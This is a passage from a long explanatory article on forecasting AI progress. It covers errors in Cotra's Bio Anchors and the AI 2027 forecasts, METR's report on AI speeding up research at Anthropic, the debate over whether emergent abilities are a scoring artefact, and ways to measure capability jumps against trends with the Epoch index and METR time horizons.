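Changing *a* from 1.3 to 3 shortens Cotra's predicted wait by about a third, from 33 years to 21, and moves her date from 2053 to about 2041. This assumes constant growth, which is unrealistic over decades, but it shows how an error in one number can shift a forecast by more than ten years.

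Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Her main source measured how much compute successive image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, a gain of nearly 70% a year. She then adjusted the figure toward slower progress, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a broadly capable AI that did not exist yet. Later research found that the measured rate of progress varies about tenfold with the task. Astral Codex Ten concludes that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left, while the most advanced models still had much room to improve.

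Improvements whose effects multiply cannot explain the surprise at GPT-3, which used an old design with much more compute. They also cannot explain why some forecasts were too high. Developers were combining better training, prompts and tools on SWE-bench Verified too, but scores were lower than forecast.

### Judging machines by what people find hard

In December 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked his blog's readers, in *On being wrong about AI*, whether they had foreseen the boom in generative AI. The first reply came from Mark Srednicki, who saw no sign that even human-level AI was close and added that ChatGPT "hasn't even learned how to multiply yet". Being unable to multiply reveals less about a language model than about a person. Language models learned to write essays before they could do arithmetic reliably, so their trouble with multiplication was a poor guide to what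 they would do next.

Unlike the other causes, this one can explain errors in both directions. Someone who ranks tasks by human effort will expect AI to master competition mathematics later than it does and robotics earlier, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but robots still lag. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

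Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't fit the explanation that they used human difficulty as their guide. Fixing real bugs is hard for people, so using that guide would have led them to expect too little progress. But by 2025 they had watched models improve at coding for years, and they may have been judging by that record instead.

### When theory gave no reason for hope

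Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, told Aaronson that in 2010 he had "of course not" seen the boom coming. Researchers thought they understood the theory fairly well, and it implied that no method would bring such progress in the foreseeable future. Radically new methods, they thought, might take a hundred years or a thousand. Belkin now thinks his field vastly overestimated both its understanding of statistical learning and the complexity of human intelligence.

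Belkin did not name the results he had in mind, but one standard kind shows how theory could discourage people. It limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the limit is

√(d / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the model is. For a neural network, d is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, so the formula gives about 7, or 700%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the limit guarantees nothing. AlexNet nevertheless did well on new pictures. The theory had never shown that large networks would fail, though it is easy to mistake the lack of a guarantee for a prediction of failure.

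Belkin's explanation fits the opinions of 2010 much better than the forecasts of 2021 and 2022. If learning theory had misled the tournament's participants, the AI experts should have been more doubtful than the superforecasters, few of whom would have known the theory. Instead, the experts were less doubtful on all four AI questions. By 2022 they also had the scaling curves, which are measurements and do not depend on the theory's guarantees.

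### Treating "I don't know" as "no change"

Aaronson made a different mistake. In a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He thought this was radical uncertainty. He later decided that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, and not on those who expected things to stay the same.

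He had described his uncertainty as being "in the exponent". If he had taken that literally, he would have concluded instead that the wait had a substantial chance of being short. Suppose it could be anything from one year to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that it lasts no more than T years is then log₁₀(T) / 4, which gives 29% for the first 15 years and 50% for the first hundred.

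Aaronson also recalls thinking in 2014 that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should make it far better. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about. Even so, he doubts he could have predicted the outcome, because he still knows of no principle that would have led him to it. Yudkowsky had not expected progress to come from scaling either.

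This diagnosis fits people who declined to forecast, but not the participants in the Hypermind contest, who expected the best MATH score to rise more than sevenfold in four years and still predicted that rise three years too late. Predicting no change can also be a good guess, and would probably have beaten both groups' forecasts on carbon capture.

### When extending a trend works

After a forecast misses, the usual advice is to trust the trend. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said in a reply to Aaronson that he was uncomfortable with this. He thinks some of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions assume little more than that exponential growth will continue. But many of those predictions came true, so Norvig trusts them more than his own.

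The tournament partly supports him, because its forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, but many of its questions concerned quantities that change slowly. A trend line through the MATH scores available in August 2021, when the test was a few months old, would have been almost flat, giving a forecast of about 7% for the following June. Minerva scored 50.3% that month. A model near the bottom of a test's scale can improve considerably before its score rises.

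Even a trend with years of data behind it can change. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later update, they doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. Over two years, time horizons would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and about 116-fold at the faster one. METR's original report had mentioned a possible speed-up, but only six data points supported it.

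The starting figures can matter as much as the slope. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to date the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They looked at coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

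log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. But METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downward, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. The same calculation gives about May 2029 if the true figure is 1.2 and September or October 2027 if it is 4, so forecasters who agree on the method can still differ by a year and a half.

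Extending a trend is most reliable when the record is much longer than the forecast period and the quantity is far from the limits of its scale. Scaling curves for loss met both conditions in 2020, but scores on the MATH benchmark in 2021 met neither. The causes of the trend also have to stay the same, which is hard to assume once AI systems start speeding up AI research.

### AI 2027 was too fast, then perhaps too slow

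*AI 2027* published dated predictions in April 2025 so that they could be checked. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assigns each measure a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified was among the slowest relative to the forecast. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The authors graded their own forecasts, and the overall grade depends on the averaging method. The mean grade for individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category.

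In August 2026 they revised the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of that change may come from the choice of measures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified. They considered public interest in AI their biggest error. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by then, but saw no sign that it had.

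Their dates for future milestones have moved both ways. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than their previous model had, partly because they now expected less help from AI in research before that point. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Then coding agents improved faster than the AI 2027 team expected, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from 2029 early in the year to November 2027 by August, while Eli Lifland's was still January 2030.

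The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main measurement, that the benchmark index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

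Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

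It is too early to call this a proven underestimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further caveats from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth look like acceleration. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much". Zvi thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some forecasters who reacted too late to earlier evidence are now overreacting.

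### How far to trust the next date

Bio Anchors shows why sensible-sounding assumptions aren't enough reason to trust a forecaster. Cotra was right that computing power would drive progress and roughly right about how fast spending would grow, but her date depended on every number in the calculation, including the one she had studied least.

Correcting that number in 2020 might not have changed the date. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure and general mood may have more or less settled the answer in advance. If so, forecasters who raised their estimate of efficiency would have lowered another estimate to keep the result sounding reasonable. The commenter doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate deceit and doesn't know whether this happened. But the same pressure could now push forecasts in the other direction, when a forecaster's colleagues all expect superintelligence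 soon.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has moved a long way from her forecast of 2053. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra did not work on METR's report or see the unredacted version. Her earlier error doesn't justify dismissing the new date or assuming that it is still too late. The new date depends mainly on whether the acceleration compounds, and the evidence for that covers about one year at one company.

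A good short-term record would not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers and their views on long-term risks. Well-informed forecasters also still disagree. In late November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI that outdoes any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation was 2040, put it at about 20%.

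## Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argue that many abilities appear in larger language models after smaller models' scores have stayed flat near zero. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

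The definition combines sharpness and unpredictability, but either can occur without the other. Water boils suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. An exchange rate can drift gradually and still be unpredictable. Much of the dispute has been about sharpness, although predictability matters more to anyone planning for the next model. Both sides plot scores against a model's size or training compute, so jumps over calendar time are a separate problem.

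### The evidence from BIG-bench

Much of the evidence came from BIG-bench, the collection of tasks that includes the emoji film puzzle. According to *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced BIG-bench, 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed to it.

In one BIG-bench task, models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Their scores then rose steeply at about 10²³ operations, in a model with 68 billion parameters. GPT-3's scores began to rise at about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters. The next larger GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, so the results don't show how scores change between those two sizes.

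Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with model size. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks, and no model beat chance on 45. Another 67 tasks were emergent, meaning that scores stayed near chance up to some size and were then clearly above it. The other 40 fit none of these patterns, for example because the scores were too noisy. The team expected reasoning tasks to be emergent more often than others but found no clear pattern, and relatively few arithmetic tasks were emergent. Srivastava and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had noticed that scores often improved suddenly on tasks with several steps or brittle scoring rules, and tended to improve gradually on tasks that mainly required knowledge.

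Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead even the models' developers. Word in Context, which is not part of BIG-bench, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 did not beat chance. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3's design might be the reason and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

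An ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though it was smaller and had used less compute. Better training data may explain this. Abilities can also emerge in small models. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps in eight-digit addition, the technique began to help at only about 40 million parameters. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) therefore treats emergence as a property of the combination of model, task, measure and prompt.

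### The argument that the jumps are a mirage

A year later, three Stanford researchers proposed that the models improve smoothly and the scoring rule creates the jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, begin with the scaling laws. They suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N, as Kaplan and colleagues had found. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, the chance of getting a single token right is

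p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

This rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the test gives credit only if all of them are right, and that an error in one token makes an error in another no more or less likely. Then

score ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
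|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The model's score barely changes between the first and second rows, even though it gets two more tokens right on average. The score then rises by 55 points between the third and fourth rows, when the model gets less than one more token right.

A small test makes the effect worse. A model in the first row gives a perfect answer about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero, and anyone reading the graph would conclude that it can't do the task. If there are also few large models to plot, the graph doesn't show the middle of the rise.

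Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single letter. Here the jump can come from a threshold: the model gets full credit if the right option has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form, in which Z is a continuous underlying score and τ is the level needed for credit:

reported score = P(Z > τ)

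Suppose Z varies from question to question in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 3. As the average of Z rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the reported score rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors in different tokens are not independent. If errors cluster, so that most answers are either perfect or badly wrong, the whole-answer score will be higher than p^L and the curve less steep. Their first premise, that loss falls smoothly with scale, matters more. Scaling laws show this for ordinary text, but the argument requires it for the task in question.

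### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and pictures

To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on longer answers jumped at the largest model. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got perfect answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

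OpenAI offered only four sizes of the model at the time, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A curve through four points can look smooth even if performance jumps somewhere between them.

For BIG-bench, the team used a measure of how much of a rise happens all at once:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step)

A step is the change from one model to the next larger one, and the emergence score is positive if the best result came from a larger model than the worst result did. Five models that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 get an emergence score of 4, while five that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 get 49. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred measures, at most five ever produced a high emergence score. In Wei's hand-assigned labels, more than 92% of emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That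 figure would be less impressive if those two measures also accounted for most of the tasks without a jump.

A better test keeps the task and the models the same and changes only the measure. The researchers took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a model gets some credit for moving closer to the right answer.

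Finally, the team created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a series correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules created the jumps reported in language models.

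GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumps from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, these scores correspond to 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. That rise looks much less abrupt, though accuracy per digit still more than doubles. The loss per digit falls about elevenfold, whereas the curve fitted by Kaplan and colleagues implies that the same growth in parameters lowers the loss on ordinary text by only about 18%. By this rough estimate, the scoring rule accounts for much of the sharpness, but the general scaling law did not indicate how fast addition would improve.

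### When only the whole answer counts

Edit distance is useful for studying a model's progress, but it is often a poor measure of the model's usefulness. A payment sent to an account number with nine of its ten digits right goes to the wrong account or nowhere. Someone who needs the whole number sees a sudden improvement, even if the model improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people want, and they don't tell anyone to stop using exact match.

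Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match could make a series of small improvements look like emergence. They rescored three BIG-bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. One of these measures was BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues object that BLEU is itself nonlinear, so a model's score rises more than proportionally as it makes fewer errors. A jump that remains under partial credit therefore doesn't rule out their explanation.

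Wei's team also measured the loss on six emergent tasks. The loss was already falling in the small LaMDA models whose scores were still at chance, which supports the mirage argument. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply, and a change in the scoring rule would not produce that bend.

### Loss thresholds

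The most direct challenge came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They also tested copies saved partway through training, which gave them many more points on the curve. Their benchmarks were MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test.

The team scored each copy by accuracy, by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score. All three began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Before that, the Brier score was no better than guessing. If the mirage argument applied here, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score should have improved steadily from the start.

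This is the opposite of what happened with LaMDA, where switching to the Brier score removed the jumps. The two teams used different models and questions, so both results may be right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the debate should shift from whether a measure is continuous to how scores compare with a baseline suited to the task. On this view, a steadily improving score means little if the model still does no better than guessing.

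Scores could stay at chance until the model reaches a loss threshold and then climb at a moderate pace. The climb would not be very sharp, but nobody could have predicted it from the scores below the threshold.

### Why smooth curves still surprise forecasters

Finding a smooth curve afterward is much easier than using one to forecast. Wei and colleagues could see the small models' loss improving but could not predict from it where the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the Stanford work had fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

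The p^L formula shows part of the difficulty. For an answer of 100 tokens, 99% accuracy per token gives a score of 37%, while 98% gives 13%. A forecaster who misjudges per-token accuracy by one percentage point can therefore get the score wrong by a factor of almost three.

A further problem with multiple-choice scores, which Schaeffer and other colleagues examined in 2024, is that they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong one 12%, and so gets the question wrong. A forecaster correctly predicts that a larger model will give the right option 20%. The larger model answers correctly if the wrong option's probability has risen to 15%, but not if it has risen to 25%. To predict the score, the forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on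 each question. The same difficulty appears in Wei's data on three multiple-choice tasks, where the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as the models grew and separated only around the size where the score rose.

### Early warning from smaller models

Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine proposed a way around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). A small model that performs at chance when given only a few examples of a task may do better after further training on that task, known as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore moves the point where the ability appears toward weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. Researchers can repeat this with different amounts of data to estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning, in larger models not yet built. The method requires training examples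 and a task that someone has already thought of, so OpenAI could not have used it to predict that GPT-3 could write Python unless someone had thought to test for that.

Another approach is to predict a model's loss first, then use the loss to predict its abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a finding that models trained on the same data with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if their size or design differs. If this holds widely, researchers can use a cheap small model to learn what a differently built one with the same loss can do. But they can't use it to learn what a model with a lower loss than any existing one will be able to do, and developers often change their training data, so the finding may not apply.

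Lourie's team also found that some irregular scaling curves come from careless experiments. Before training, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. The team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could fit it accurately. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a badly tuned small model can perform worse than it should, which exaggerates the improvement at the next size. Even with careful tuning, small errors in the fitted curve grow when researchers extend it to much larger models.

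### Thirty runs that differ only in random seed

Nearly all the curves in this dispute are based on one training run per model size. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines things like the network's initial parameters. A different seed might have moved the point at which an ability appeared. Researchers can afford to train very small models 30 times, but not large ones.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer networks with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language in which some sequences repeat. He tracked induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has already appeared. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, a model capable of induction predicts "Okafor". Induction appeared at step 5,650 of training in the earliest network and 31% later, at step 7,400, in the last, a difference due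 to the seed alone. The spread in large models could be wider or narrower.

Howe also tried to predict when each network would acquire induction. Induction depends on a simpler component, a previous-token head, which records which token came just before each position. Without it, the network can't find the word that followed the earlier "Ms". In all 30 networks this component formed first, a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The networks developed it in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977).

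The training loss ranked the networks equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, and by then the change was already under way. A measure can therefore follow an ability closely and still be useless for forecasting it.

Howe used 15 of the networks to set a prediction range 300 steps wide, and the other 15 all fell within it. He then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. It worked for 10 out of 10 with a wider design and sparser repetition, and for 9 out of 10 that learned a different artificial language. He also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction, because their text contained no repetition or they had only one layer, and the rule produced no false alarms.

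He then set out to break the rule. In a new language where knowing the previous token was useful for another reason, the component formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, so all ten set off a false alarm. Combining it with an early sign of copying in the model's behavior removed the false alarms. The fixed interval of 975 steps failed too, since halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, a ratio worked better:

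step at which induction appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the early signal

In a final test at a new learning rate, all five networks fell within the range that he had set around this ratio.

The experiments are careful, but one person ran them on a single graphics card and registered the predictions in his own public repository, not with a third party. They cover one ability, and researchers already knew which component came before it. For most abilities that worry people, nobody knows of such a component. The method also predicts when an ability will appear during a training run, whereas most of the dispute is about how large a model has to be. Howe found the same order of events in three families of public models, but he could not test forecasts for individual seeds there because each configuration had only one run.

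An earlier study, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), is less convincing. Hong and Hong trained a network of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report a distinct transition from fragments to real words that the loss curve did not show. But some of their measures count whole words, and a word is correct only if every letter is. Under the p^L argument, such counts should rise steeply even if the network learns its letters gradually.

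### Where the two sides agree

The published papers disagree less than the headlines suggest. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article for general readers, Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His paper is more careful, saying that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in it rules out real ones and other cases might be genuinely abrupt. Wei and colleagues had said from the start that exact-match scoring could exaggerate a jump.

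Both sides therefore accept that a scoring rule can make gradual progress look sudden, and that this does not settle every case. Both also have reason to distrust a jump found by searching through results. BIG-bench has about 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families, which gives nearly 90,000 possible combinations, so some would show striking curves by chance alone.

Researchers still disagree about how often a jump in scores reflects a real threshold. A better measure makes scores more predictable, but Lourie and colleagues report that some irregularity remains. They cite one of their earlier studies, in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

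*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checking whether a claimed jump still appears with a different measure, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard questions are examined separately. It also suggests checking whether anyone can find a mechanism behind the jump. Much of the jump in arithmetic, the most famous example, disappears when the measure is edit distance. The jump on MMLU holds up better, since Du's team found the same threshold with all three measures.

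## How to measure a jump against a trend

The dispute over emergence compares larger models with smaller ones. Someone who says that AI jumped in a particular month is comparing a new model with what people could have expected by that date, which requires a trend line. AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, worked out a measure for such claims in a study of the history of technology. It expresses a jump as years of progress made at once:

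years of progress = (new record − value the trend predicted for that date) / earlier gain per year

Suppose the world's longest bridge span has been growing by 5 meters a year, and a new bridge beats the trend by 100 meters. That jump equals 20 years of progress at the usual rate (100 ÷ 5). If a quantity grows by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount, the same calculation uses its logarithm.

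AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity if it equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large one if it equaled more than 100. By 2020 it had examined nearly 40 trends and found ten events that were clearly large discontinuities and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power for a given weight, and the 1858 telegraph cable, measured by the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic. The researchers had looked for trends where they suspected a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology generally than these numbers suggest. The image-recognition network AlexNet represented less than ten years of progress, although the trend before it consisted of only two years of competition results.

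### Two trend lines for AI

AI capability has no standard unit of measurement like the meter. Benchmarks saturate, as Rein, a researcher at METR, recalls in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones, so they can't be combined into a long trend line. Two groups have tried to solve this problem.

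Epoch AI's solution, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks, 37 of them around the start of 2026 according to Ajeya Cotra. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points above that level should score 88%, and one 10 points below it 12%. Many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so software can find the values that best fit all the scores. This puts two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) mentions two fixed points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

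An index point means little by itself. Cotra translated a score of 169 into about 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, but expected the actual result to be a little lower. A model's score can also rise because its mathematics improves, even if its writing stays the same. And if developers train models for the kinds of tests in the index, the models' scores will rise faster than their other abilities.

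METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. Its original version combined three sets of software tasks, which ranged from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that occupy an expert for eight hours. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, b is the steepness of the curve and H is the model's 50% time horizon. If H is 4 hours and b is 0.6, the model should complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works, and it applies only to tasks like those in the test.

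To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. METR attributed that high upper limit to limited test data. Cotra wrote soon afterward that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The trend line is therefore least certain at its newest end, where a recent jump would show up.

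### One release, several answers

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It scored 5.9 points above the previous record on Epoch's index. Before 2024 the record had been rising by roughly 8 points a year, so the gain equals

5.9 / 8 ≈ 0.74 years, or about nine months

Strictly, AI Impacts' measure counts only the part of a jump that is above the trend. If the old record had stood for three months, the trend alone would have added 2 points, leaving 3.9 points, or about six months of progress. Either way, o1-preview fell far short of a ten-year discontinuity, which would have taken 80 points. The whole gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the best model at the end of 2025 was 24 points.

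The ten-year threshold may be too strict for this field. OpenAI built the first GPT in 2018, so a model released in 2024 would have had to make more progress at once than language models of this design had made in their entire history. A threshold of six months or a year would be more useful, but then whether a model counts as a jump can depend on which trend it is measured against.

The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had calculated that horizons doubled every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. The table shows how long the trend would take to produce each gain under different assumptions, without subtracting the progress expected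 between releases.

| Gain | Trend used | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 5.9 index points | 8 points a year, the rate before 2024 | 9 months |
| o1-preview, 5.9 index points | 15 points a year, the later rate | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 6 to 12 hours | Doubling time since 2019 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 6 to 12 hours | Doubling time since 2023 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 6 to 12 hours | Doubling time since 2024 | 3 months |
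| Claude Opus 4.6, 6 to 12 hours | Hours gained per year since GPT-3.5 | 3 years |

The last row is based on the horizon growing by a fixed number of hours each year. The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 three years later, an average gain of 2 hours a year. But most of those hours came in the last few months, so on this scale almost every new record looks like a jump. The logarithmic scale is better because earlier progress forms a nearly straight line on it.

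No such argument settles when the trend should start. A trend from 2019 includes models that could barely write a paragraph, and one from 2024 covers only a few releases. The later rate has another disadvantage for judging o1-preview, because nobody could have known it when the model came out and the model's own score helped to raise it.

Whether a model shows a jump also depends on the success rate the test requires. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon recorded at 50% success, but at 80% success its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

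### Steps and slopes

A step raises the level of ability once, after which progress continues at its old rate. A slope change makes every later year faster. A trend line can contain both:

score = old trend + s + d × (years since the change)

Here s is the size of the step and d is the increase in the yearly rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a slope change to April 2024, after which the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year. That is roughly 90% faster than before, so d is about 7. In ten months, this increase adds as many points beyond the old trend as o1-preview did. In two years it adds 14 points, or 21 months of progress at the old rate, even if no single release looks remarkable.

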